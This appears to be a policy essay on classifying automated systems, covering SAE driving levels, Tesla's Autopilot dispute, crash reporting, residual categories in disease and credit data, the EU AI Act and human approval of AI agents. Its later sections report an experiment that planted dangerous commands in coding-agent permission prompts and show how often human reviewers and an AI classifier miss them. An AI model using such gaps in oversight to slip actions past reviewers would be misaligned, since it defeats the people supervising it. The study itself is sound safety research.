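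Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla argued the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The judge instead saw "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla did not deal with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days.

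Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada, but four days before the announcement it had sued to overturn the finding (Carscoops, *Tesla Complied With California Regulators, Then Sued Them Anyway*, 2026).

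Tesla's customers have had less success than the state. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), a federal appeals court threw out an order on 16 October 2026 that had let Californian customers bring class actions over the self-driving claims. The customers then asked the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to clarify the standard for such cases, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The dispute is about whether they can sue as a group and leaves open whether the advertising deceived them.

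Tesla benefited from its system's low automation level with the permit office and from the system's impressive name with buyers. A company could do the same with a refund agent by telling a regulator that a clerk approves every payment while telling shops that they will no longer need the clerk. Advertising can affect a product's class under the EU AI Act, but in California the DMV made Tesla change its advertising and the system stayed at Level 2.

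### Counting disengagements

Journalists often ranked California's permit holders by miles driven per disengagement, which made cautious companies look worse. A test driver who switched to manual control near a school as a precaution added to the company's disengagement count, while one who waited to see whether the car could handle the situation did not.

Companies also differed in what they counted as a disengagement. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles between September 2014 and November 2015, or one every 1,240 miles. Google explained that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it did not count. If it had counted every exit and the total had been 5,000, the average would have been one every 85 miles.

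The California DMV dropped disengagement reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old rules required companies to report any deactivation, even a precautionary or routine one, which is broader than Google's reading. The DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably.

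The new measure no longer penalises a careful test driver. But the company has to decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or as a precaution, and has an interest in calling it a precaution, so two companies could still report different numbers for the same driving.

Other parts of the rules give the DMV more to compare. Companies must report miles travelled, hard braking and cars that get stuck, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. A regulator with these powers can restrict a company's cars in steps, without moving them to another class.

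Manufacturers must still test with a safety driver before they test without one. They must also describe their safety case, which is their evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules open the state to automated trucks over 10,000 pounds but don't change the state utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxis.

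The most important change for classification may be a short addition to the definition of an autonomous vehicle. It lists evidence beyond the manufacturer's own description that the DMV may use to decide whether a car qualifies, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media. The rules are too new to show whether the DMV will use this evidence to reclassify a system that its manufacturer calls Level 2.

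### The federal crash-reporting order

Level 2 systems appear in federal crash data. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered named companies to report certain crashes in which automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* puts Levels 3 to 5 in one class, with stricter reporting duties than Level 2. The reports don't give the exact level within that class, so NHTSA has to ask for the level if it investigates.

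The table compares what companies must report under the 2025 version of the federal order and California's 2026 rules. California also collects its own crash reports from permit holders.

| Event | Customer's Level 2 car | Test car at Level 3 or above in California |
|---|---|---|
| The driver takes over as a precaution and avoids a crash | No report | No takeover report |
| The driver takes over after a system failure and avoids a crash | No report | Report to the state |
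| The car hits a parked car and does $2,000 of damage | No report | Monthly federal report |
| A crash leaves a car needing a tow, with no injuries or airbags | No report | Federal report within five days |
| An airbag inflates | Federal report within five days | Federal report within five days |

So if a Level 2 driver grabs the wheel ten times a week to prevent a collision, those interventions appear in neither set of reports. Regulators learn only about serious crashes that the driver and the system together failed to prevent, so they may not notice that a system is poor if its drivers are attentive.

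Companies have misclassified systems even when they had only two classes to choose from. NHTSA reports that companies sometimes filed Level 2 systems under Levels 3 to 5, and vice versa, and that it is working with them to correct the records. It does not say whether the errors were deliberate. This is still better evidence about self-classification than the EU AI Act exercises, because the companies were filing real reports under a legal duty.

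### What the crash counts can show

NHTSA's first figures, released in 2022, listed 130 crashes for Levels 3 to 5 and 392 for Level 2. Teslas were involved in about 70 percent of the Level 2 crashes, according to CBT News' *Tesla makes up 70% of self-driving vehicle crashes in U.S*, which also reported the totals. The headline calls Level 2 cars self-driving even though they need a driver, which shows how easily the classes get mixed up. NHTSA had injury information for only 98 of the Level 2 crashes, a quarter of the total.

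The numbers have grown since. Electrek's (2026) analysis of the federal data found that Teslas with driver assistance were in 207 reported crashes in May 2026, a monthly record. AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* puts Tesla's total at 3,763, about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, NHTSA's Sierra Espeland (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes for Levels 4 and 5 from July 2021 to June 2025.

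None of these figures gives a crash rate, because companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have on the road or how far the cars travel. Suppose one company's cars crash 200 times in 2 billion miles and another's crash 20 times in 50 million. The first company would report ten times as many crashes, but its cars crash once every 10 million miles and the second company's once every 2.5 million. Even these rates could mislead if one company's cars drove mostly on motorways and the other's in city centres.

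Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. Some receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. Tesla's large share of reported crashes could therefore reflect more dangerous systems, more miles driven, better data or some mixture of these. But a 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Markey points out that even Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications equipment.

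Report totals are also a poor guide to which class has more crashes, because the two classes have different reporting rules. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates about 5,425 crash reports a year for Levels 3 to 5 and 3,704 for Level 2. But 2,615 of the reports for the higher levels would be monthly ones about less serious crashes, which makers of Level 2 systems don't have to report. Without them, the higher levels would have 2,810 reports, fewer than Level 2.

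The public knows less than NHTSA does because a company can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the description of the crash. Electrek reports that Tesla redacts nearly every detail of what happened.

The insurers' research group IIHS asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage figures. NHTSA declined because it uses its crash-reporting order as an early warning of possible defects and can request mileage when it investigates. That is a reasonable defence of the order, since one report of a car driving into a parked fire engine can justify an investigation without a crash rate. But without mileage figures, the order's data cannot show whether cars at one automation level are safer than cars at another.

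### How far agents resemble cars

SAE could draw a clear line at Level 3 because it had first defined the driving task and left out decisions about where to go. An agent often makes the equivalent decisions. If a manager asks the shop's agent to reduce complaints, it may decide to refund customers, rewrite the returns page or chase the courier, and there is no agreed list of what reducing complaints involves. A scheme that classifies individual tasks, as Liu and Liu's does for hospitals, comes closer to SAE's approach than one that assigns one level to the whole agent.

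A car feature's level also means little without the conditions in which the feature works. SAE notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs much more capable technology. Similarly, two agents that pay refunds unsupervised could share a level even if one pays from a $1,000 account and the other from the shop's main account.

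A car also has a registered owner and a number plate. The DMV stopped Uber's trial by cancelling 16 registrations, and the police could have identified the cars on the street by their plates. A shop can run fifty copies of an agent, delete them and start again with another provider the same afternoon. Officials would have no similar registration to cancel unless a law created a register.

An agent can change between sessions, too. A manager might connect it to the payroll system one day and raise its spending limit the next. Carmakers also change their products through software updates, but they usually decide what goes into an update and know which cars receive it. Many agents get their tools and permissions from the customer, so the builder may not know what its product can now do. That weakens the case for basing an agent's level on its builder's design intent.

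Despite these differences, the lessons from Uber and Tesla apply to AI agents better than the driving levels themselves do. Both disputes were about whether a person's supervision put a system in a class with lighter requirements, and companies can make the same argument about an agent. Any prediction that they will do so as readily is an inference from two companies in one state.

### What SAE says its levels are for

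SAE describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". The levels impose no requirements, and a higher number does not mean a safer or more advanced system. SAE also rejects fractions such as Level 2.5, because they would blur who is responsible for which part of the driving. A regulator may attach duties to the levels but has to justify them separately. California's lighter treatment of Level 2 makes sense only if drivers supervise their cars, and J3016 does not claim that they do.

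There is a good case for keeping the levels. The person behind the wheel can learn from them whether to watch the road, which a detailed risk score would not show. The DMV could also judge Tesla's advertising against the distinction between assisting a driver and replacing one.

Regulators have also filled gaps without redrawing the levels. California's disengagement reports omitted Level 2, but NHTSA could name that level in its 2021 order and start collecting reports of serious crashes involving Level 2 vehicles. In 2026, a commenter asked the agency to drop Level 2 from the order. NHTSA refused because the reports had already informed numerous investigations, and it now plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

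## What falls into the leftover categories

SAE's Level 0 includes every car without a higher-level feature, so a forty-year-old hatchback is in the same class as a new car that can brake by itself in an emergency. Level 0 is a residual category, the class for whatever fits nowhere else. Any scheme that has to place every case needs one, because its designers can list only so many classes and cannot foresee every case. A clerk whose case matches none of the listed classes can force it into the nearest one, tick "other" or leave the form blank, which has much the same effect as ticking "other".

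More classes help only up to a point. Bowker and Star note that a form with 20,000 boxes would be useless for entering data. The original international list of diseases had about 200 categories because no more would fit on the census sheets then in use.

Some cases are left over because they are too new to have a class. Star (2010) gives the early years of AIDS as an example in *Residual Categories*. Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer that had mostly affected elderly men of Jewish or eastern European descent, began to appear in otherwise healthy younger men in San Francisco in the late 1970s. Doctors linked the illness with gay men, and one early name for it was "gay-related immune deficiency". That name left out people who had caught it from blood transfusions, and their cases stayed unclassified for several years.

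Other cases, such as an agent that answers customers, pays refunds and sorts job applications, fit several classes at once. If a scheme allows each thing to belong in only one place, Bowker and Star expect its residual categories to become "clogged and bloated".

Leftover categories also hold cases that nobody had a reason to examine. Star compares them to the contents of a junk drawer, such as a few stamps, a blurred receipt and a tool whose use everyone has forgotten. Nobody goes through the drawer because it lets the household get on with other things.

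The label on a leftover category rarely shows why a case was put there. People may tick "none of the above" on a survey because they are afraid, annoyed or puzzled by the question, and anyone reading the results sees the same tick.

### How a death gets its code

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains, has included leftover categories for more than a century. A doctor who certifies a death lists the chain of events that led to it, from the final event back to the disease or injury that started it, and then any other conditions that contributed. Official statistics count only the disease or injury that started the chain, known as the underlying cause.

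*Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes a child who catches pneumonia, does not get proper care and dies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The underlying cause is pneumonia. But doctors often have little training in the ICD's rules, and if the child's doctor writes only "sepsis", readers of the statistics cannot tell whether the sepsis began with pneumonia, malaria or a road accident.

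A coder uses a "not elsewhere classified" code when the doctor has named the cause but the scheme has no separate code for it. The ICD needs such codes because it lists only diseases common enough to matter statistically. Ill-defined codes are for deaths where the scheme may well have a suitable code but the death certificate gives too little information to choose it. *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records* gives as examples "sudden death" and "accidental exposure to unspecified factor". The ICD also has codes for symptoms, since it covers illness as well as death, and coders sometimes use these for deaths.

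A cutoff based on numbers can put important cases in a leftover category. The classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups for jobs that too few people hold to be listed separately. Star notes that this rule puts the Prime Minister among the leftovers, and that a similar rule for diseases would put a rare case of plague there too.

Public health researchers call codes that don't identify a usable underlying cause "garbage codes". Murray and Lopez introduced the term in 1996, according to *Garbage codes in the Norwegian Cause of Death Registry 1996–2019*. Johnson and colleagues found that the vaguest of these codes covered from 3.7 to 67.3 percent of a country's registered deaths in 2015. The share tended to be lower in more developed countries. Across all their data it was 16.9 percent, and the yearly share never fell below 13.5 percent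 between 1980 and 2019.

*Improving the usefulness of US mortality data* puts the American share at 9.9 percent, using a different list of codes. The share was 5.3 percent among people aged 15 to 19 and 14 percent among children under five. *Are cause of death data fit for purpose?* compared 20 countries and found that the most common garbage codes, such as senility and heart failure, were similar in rich and poor countries, so poor record-keeping is probably not the whole explanation.

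The size of a leftover category also matters less than how much its labels leave open. Sepsis can follow from almost any disease or injury, but "unspecified stroke" leaves only three types of stroke to choose from. *Redistribution of garbage codes to underlying causes of death* reports that 33,000 deaths in Italy in 2017 were coded as an unspecified type of stroke and 15,000 as an unspecified type of diabetes. Together they made up a quarter of the country's deaths with garbage codes, but a health planner still knew that those people had died of stroke or diabetes.

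### Moving deaths out of the leftovers

Researchers can estimate where the vaguely coded deaths belong and move them there, which they call redistribution. One method relies on certificates where the doctor recorded both sepsis and its underlying cause. From these, Johnson and colleagues estimate the fraction of deaths from each cause that involve sepsis, f, and multiply it by the number of deaths from that cause, D. The share of the unexplained sepsis deaths that goes to cause c is then

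share = (f_c × D_c) / Σ(f × D)

where the sum covers all the plausible causes. Suppose an invented country has 200 deaths coded only as sepsis, and only three causes that could explain them:

| Cause | Deaths before | Fraction with sepsis | Deaths with sepsis | Added from the 200 | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 25 | 1,025 |
| Pneumonia | 900 | 30% | 270 | 135 | 1,035 |
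| Diabetes | 400 | 20% | 80 | 40 | 440 |

Pneumonia overtakes lung cancer as the leading cause of death, although nobody has learned anything new about any of the 200 people. Johnson and colleagues compared real figures for Brazil, the United States, Japan and France before and after redistribution, and the distribution of deaths among causes changed in all four countries.

The method assumes that people with vague death certificates died of the same causes as people with careful ones. That assumption may be wrong if the vague certificates come mostly from overworked rural hospitals. The method also requires records of every condition on each certificate, which are hard to obtain because of privacy rules. Johnson and colleagues could use it for only about a third of the garbage-coded deaths and relied on other methods for the rest.

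They also grade each country's data by multiplying the share of deaths it registers by the share of registered deaths without one of the vaguest codes. A country that registers 90 percent of deaths and gives 20 percent of those one of the vaguest codes would score 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. The grade falls when officials cannot tell what a person died of or never hear of the death.

### People without a credit score

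American lenders often rely on credit scores, which are available only for people with a suitable borrowing record. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) calls adults with no record "credit invisible". Others have a record too thin or too old to score. The CFPB's *New research report on the geography of credit invisibility* notes that even creditworthy people in these groups can have trouble borrowing.

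In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 25.9 million adults were credit invisible in December 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) lowered that figure to 13.5 million. Because the bureau had no list of invisible people to count, it had subtracted the number of adults with credit records from the number of adults in the census. Its sample of records left out people who had only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, which made the estimate too high. A smaller error partly offset this, because the bureau counted people as having a record when they had only an inquiry from a lender.

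| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record without a score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The correction mostly moved people from one leftover group to another. The share of adults without a usable score in 2010 fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percent. But the two groups need different help. Someone with an old record may only need to use a credit card again, while someone with no record has to persuade a lender to give them credit for the first time.

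The 2015 figures also counted about 15 percent of Black and Hispanic adults as credit invisible, compared with 9 percent of white adults, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB: 25-Million-Plus Americans Deemed "Credit Invisible"*. The correction gives no new figures by race, so it does not show how much of that gap came from the missing records.

Any error in the starting numbers carries over into a count made by subtraction. A regulator would have this problem if they estimated the number of minimal-risk agents by subtracting the registered high-risk ones from a total. There is also no census of agents to supply that total.

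In *Classification Situations* (2013), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue that American lenders used to divide people into those who could borrow and those who could not. Credit scoring later let lenders accept many of the people they had excluded, on terms that depended on the score and could be expensive.

Star describes credit-card companies that also judge customers by what they buy. She had heard that buying fancy birdseed helped a customer's rating and buying a skull-shaped gear knob hurt it. People too poor to buy the right things get a lower rating, even though the company knows very little about them. Similarly, an insurer might cover an agent it cannot classify but charge more.

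### Minimal risk as a leftover class

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe the Act's minimal-risk class as a residual category for systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. They recognise three levels of risk instead of the usual four because they don't treat the transparency duties as a separate level. Under their classification, the shop's refund agent is a minimal-risk system despite its transparency duties.

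The refund agent enters this class without anyone having to estimate how much harm it could do. The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but the provider of a system that is clearly on neither list doesn't have to assess either. Gasiola and colleagues add that neither the law's original impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk.

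Lawmakers did consider risk when they drew up the lists. Gasiola and colleagues read the minimal-risk class as a decision to accept the remaining risk because the burden of regulating it would outweigh the benefit. But lawmakers made that decision for the whole class, which covers both familiar products they could judge harmless, such as spam filters, and agents they could not judge because nobody had built them yet.

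A lender may refuse a person because she has no credit record, without checking whether she is reliable. The AI Act treats missing information in the opposite way, leaving an agent alone because it is not on a list, even though nobody has checked whether it is dangerous.

### Three agents that are hard to place

We can still only infer how agents will fit the Act's classes. The shop might have one assistant that handles refunds, orders stock and helps with hiring. Each Annex III entry describes a purpose, what the AI does, who uses it and whom it affects, and a general assistant may match parts of several entries. But the provider's own description largely decides the class, so an agent with no single purpose is unlikely to fall into a leftover category by accident.

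An agent that another agent assembles at run time is harder to classify. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to find a new warehouse worker. The assistant creates a helper agent, gives it a folder of applications and deletes it once it has picked five people to interview. The helper has done work that the Act lists as high-risk, but it had no instructions for use, advertising or technical documents to establish its intended purpose. It probably makes most sense to treat the helper as part of the assistant, which would then need the stricter class. But a regulator could conclude this only after learning that the helper had existed.

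Groups of agents can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of trading agents that together amplify a false signal and disrupt a market. The Commission's draft guidelines include a rule on linked agents, but it may not cover these agents because they make no decisions about individuals and might belong to rival firms. Annex III does not list trading, so each agent could be classed as minimal-risk, and the Act has no class for the group. Financial regulators could still act against the firms under other laws.

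### Gaps in the lists of AI risks

La Malfa and colleagues also tested whether existing classifications of AI risks cover what can go wrong with agents at work. They used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 tasks from an American database of occupations. Workers from ten occupations rated the plausibility of a sample at an average of 4.03 out of 5. The researchers added 222 real incidents and 11 failures from another study, sorted everything into 15 categories, and looked for each category in ten existing classifications.

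Nine of the ten classifications had a full match for discriminatory outcomes. None had a full match for operational or strategic failures, and most did not cover them at all. Erroneous actions, such as misreading a customer's request or giving bad advice, made up 30.6 percent of the imagined scenarios, but only two classifications had a full match for them. If the refund agent misread hundreds of complaints and halted the shop's returns desk, someone using most of these classifications would have to file the problem under a vague heading or leave it out.

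This is evidence of gaps in the lists, but not of how often agents fail in these ways. La Malfa and colleagues wrote the 15 categories and then judged how well other people's lists matched them, which favours their own list. Some of the gaps may be deliberate, since a list of harms to the public has little reason to include a company's strategic mistakes. The researchers added the category for geopolitical and security risks only because of the real incidents, since the language model had generated no such risks.

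A further test showed that a scheme can have a leftover category that isn't labeled as one. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify five scenarios each, using three lists, with the option of answering "no good fit". When workers used the AI Risk Repository's seven broad categories, 52 percent of the answers went into "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Yet the workers found some category for more than 96 percent of the scenarios, so the rate of "no good fit" answers alone would have suggested that the list worked well.

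Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, found no missing category in their list, though they studied company disclosures about AI in general, not agents. They used a language model to sort mentions of AI in 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies, with ten categories for the risks. To check the list, they had a model create its own labels for 100 passages about AI risks. It classified 96 of them and produced 107 labels, which the researchers merged by hand into eight themes. Six themes matched existing categories directly. The other two, data governance and model ethics, had no exact match, so the researchers noted the closest categories.

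This is a fairly forgiving test, because a theme that doesn't fit any category can still be put in the closest one. The sample was also small. If a missing type of risk came up in one passage in 100, a random sample of 96 would contain no example of it about 38 percent of the time (0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 0.38). The real chance of missing it was probably higher, because the passages came from only 15 companies and those from the same company are likely to resemble each other. Four of the ten categories, including operational failures, did not appear among the eight themes.

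Jaworski and Sutton also used a residual label, "general/ambiguous", for mentions of AI that did not describe its use, a risk, a supplier or an actual harm. The share of reports with at least one such mention rose from 12.2 percent in 2020 to 56.1 percent in 2025, when the label was the most common. Only 6.9 percent of the 2025 reports mentioned AI solely in this general way. The label probably grew because companies talked about AI more loosely, which new categories would not fix.

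The two studies do not contradict each other, because La Malfa and colleagues looked for risks that might arise, while Jaworski and Sutton looked for risks that companies had already described. Neither study tested classes defined by a law.

### The case for a large leftover class

A large leftover category can be good policy. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act imposes rules only where the harm they would prevent outweighs the burden on companies and regulators. That is sensible for much business software. In appliedAI's exercise, 44 of the 106 systems were clearly low-risk. A long risk assessment for a spam filter, for example, would protect hardly anyone. Minimal-risk systems are still subject to consumer and data-protection law, and the Act encourages their providers to follow voluntary codes of conduct.

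This defence is convincing for systems that someone has examined and found harmless, but much weaker for systems that nobody has examined, and the Act puts both in the same class. The incentives are also worse than in disease coding. A doctor usually gains nothing by writing "sepsis", whereas a provider saves money if its agent is classed as minimal-risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that if providers can choose how to measure risk, they may use "risk hacking" to get their systems into a lower class.

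Health researchers can also reclassify their leftover cases more easily than AI regulators can. Even a death with a vague code comes with an age, a sex, a place and a year, so researchers can estimate which category it belongs in. The provider of a minimal-risk agent does not have to file anything, so a regulator who later suspected that many such agents were dangerous would have no records to reclassify. The Commission can add uses to the Annex III list only if they pose at least as much risk as those already on it, and it would have to find evidence of that risk elsewhere, such as in court cases or press reports.

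Judging a class by its typical member can also hide a rare but serious case. Bowker and Star contrast a public health official, who wants to hear about even one case of plague, with a statistician, for whom a single case is irrelevant. Lawmakers who leave thousands of tools unregulated because the typical one is harmless reason like the statistician, and they are probably right about most of those tools. But if one agent in the class can empty a hospital's bank account, even a single failure matters.

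## The work that the classes do not record

In the late 1980s, a team of nursing researchers in Iowa began to list what nurses do for patients. Hospital records contained very little of this work. In *Classifying Nursing Work*, Bowker, Star and Spasser report that nursing records were the first that hospitals destroyed once a patient had gone home. Administrators didn't need them for the accounts, and doctors considered them irrelevant to research. Yet by one estimate nurses spent 28 to 34 percent of their time handling information, much of it for doctors and administrators.

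The team's Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) originally had 336 entries, called interventions. Each has a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. "Cough Enhancement", for example, covers things a nurse does to help a patient breathe. The team hoped hospitals would use the list to compare nursing across wards and regions, study which care worked, and calculate what it cost.

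Bowker and Star attended the team's meetings as research for *Sorting Things Out*, which describes three conflicting aims. Comparability requires every hospital to use the same labels. Visibility requires enough detail to show what nurses do. Control concerns how much of the work the scheme dictates and how much it leaves to nurses' discretion.

A hospital for the elderly has no use for the label "Newborn Care", but if every hospital dropped the labels it didn't need, nobody could compare hospitals. The team therefore asked hospitals to adopt all the labels and definitions, and let them make modest changes to the activities listed under each label.

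Some work was hard to code. NIC lists humour as an intervention, but Bowker and Star ask whether sarcasm counts and how anyone would pay for it. Reassurance and anticipation are just as hard to code. A nurse may prevent a problem by moving a patient's hand closer to a button, which leaves no event to record. The act sounds trivial when described in full, and a heading like "support" could cover many other acts.

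The team left administrative work out of the first two editions, partly to present nursing as hands-on care. Bowker and Star call such omissions doubly invisible. Readers of a list that claims to be complete have no reason to look for what is missing.

Listing nurses' work also exposed it to scrutiny. A manager who wants to save money can use NIC as a list of jobs to give to cheaper staff, starting with those that look unskilled. Bowker and colleagues describe how the NIC team protected nurses by keeping some entries ambiguous and not specifying the small steps within each intervention. Bowker and colleagues were still unsure how much harm this visibility would do, so their account shows why nurses feared surveillance and job cuts but not how many hospitals used NIC for either.

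### When being seen helps

Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People judge work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished product, and they negotiate over which indicators count. A summary by Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisation research, distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, people see the product but not the worker. A family may enjoy a clean kitchen and treat the cleaner as what Star and Strauss call a "non-person". In the second, people see the worker but not the product. A nurse is in plain view at the bedside, but much of her work goes unnoticed.

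Whether visibility helps workers therefore depends on who reads the indicators and what those readers can decide. Nurses benefited from a record that justified their jobs, since a hospital cannot reward work that is missing from its information systems. But they were at risk if an accountant could use the same record to cut those jobs without consulting them. Nurses also had the unusual advantage of designing NIC themselves, so they could choose what to leave vague. Researchers, companies and legislators wrote the schemes for AI agents, and a clerk who approves refunds has had little chance to shape them.

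### One approval, from prompt to log

A class such as "a human approves each action" names a role but does not specify how many hours the person works, what she knows, how many requests she handles, or whether she can refuse one without getting into trouble.

Suppose the shop's agent wants to refund $740 for a coffee machine. It has read three emails and examined two photographs, but the clerk's prompt shows only the amount, the order number and the words "arrived damaged". She opens the photographs and sees a different model. She searches the customer's earlier orders and finds that he bought both machines and sent the wrong pictures. She asks for the right ones and approves the refund. The next request looks much the same, but her manager has now told her to clear the queue before lunch, so she approves it in two seconds.

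| | Coffee machine | Next request | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approved | Approved | Yes |
| Name of the clerk | Hers | Hers | Yes |
| Evidence she checked | Photographs and earlier orders | None | No |
| Time she spent thinking | Six minutes | Two seconds | No |
| Pressure to approve | None | Instruction to clear the queue | No |

A more detailed log could record when each prompt appeared. An auditor would then notice the two-second approval, but could not tell whether the clerk had spent the other six minutes checking photographs or doing something unrelated.

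The classes also do not record workload. A clerk who spends six minutes on each request can handle 80 in an eight-hour shift. If the shop sends her 400, she has only 72 seconds for each and has to skip checks, but the arrangement stays in the same class.

### What people do with approval prompts

Researchers have measured human approval mostly among users of coding agents. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops.

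The rise in interruptions could mean that experienced users watch closely, or that new users have less need to interrupt because the agent already stops for their approval. Either way, interrupting is work that a count of approvals would leave out. Users most often interrupted, in 32 percent of cases, to give the agent missing technical information or correct it.

For customers' own agents, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. Anthropic used its own model to judge this from the surrounding text, and the company could not see later reviews in customers' systems. The figures also don't show whether the human was paying attention.

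Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of attention. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

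Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Boredom may explain the drop, but the late group may also have included more careless testers from the start, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97 percent if only the other 3 percent were bad. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known.

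A high number of refusals can also mislead an auditor into thinking that users are catching the dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and ten are dangerous. If users refuse 3 percent, the log will contain 300 refusals. If they catch dangerous requests as rarely as the testers did, only one or two of those refusals will have stopped anything dangerous.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or they may have more opinions about it. Anthropic doesn't separate these explanations, but the gap between plans and single commands suggests that what a reviewer sees matters as well as whether there is a reviewer.

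Many users have also reduced how many approval prompts they get. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. A taxonomy that classed Claude Code by its old default, in which a person approved each action, would have misclassified those sessions.

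Since August 2026, "auto mode" has been the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. In this mode, a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The software developer Simon Willison points out that it did not block the other 11 percent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

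Anthropic was explaining why it had replaced human approval in its product, so it had an interest in these results. The testers also had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. A company with a lot of money in its refund account might train its clerks better and give them fewer requests. But the experiment is good evidence that a person can be asked to approve every action and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

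This is a problem for schemes that sort agents by the human's role. Turning on auto mode removes routine human approval, which would move an agent into a class for greater independence. Yet in Anthropic's test, auto mode caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as human approval did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic advised policymakers not to require manual approval of every action, because it adds friction without necessarily improving safety. Auto mode still relies on people for difficult cases, since Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

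Supervision also takes an unknown share of people's working time. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that figure covers everything from writing requests to reading results. A manager who knew only the agent's class would not know whether overseeing it took an hour a week or most of someone's job.

### The staff behind driverless cars

SAE's Level 4 does not record the remote workers who help driverless cars. When a driverless taxi meets a confusing road closure, its software can send a remote worker in an office a request for advice. The worker may answer a question or suggest a path, and the software determines whether the car follows the advice.

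In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, by day or by night. The companies' replies disclose locations and some working conditions:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Hours or monitoring disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12-hour shifts, recorded sessions |
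| May Mobility | Michigan | Shifts of 7¾ hours, recorded screens |
| Motional | Nevada | Time taken to connect and resolve a request |
| Nuro | United States | Performance monitoring |
| Tesla | Texas, California | About 7½ hours of active work per shift, weekly audits |
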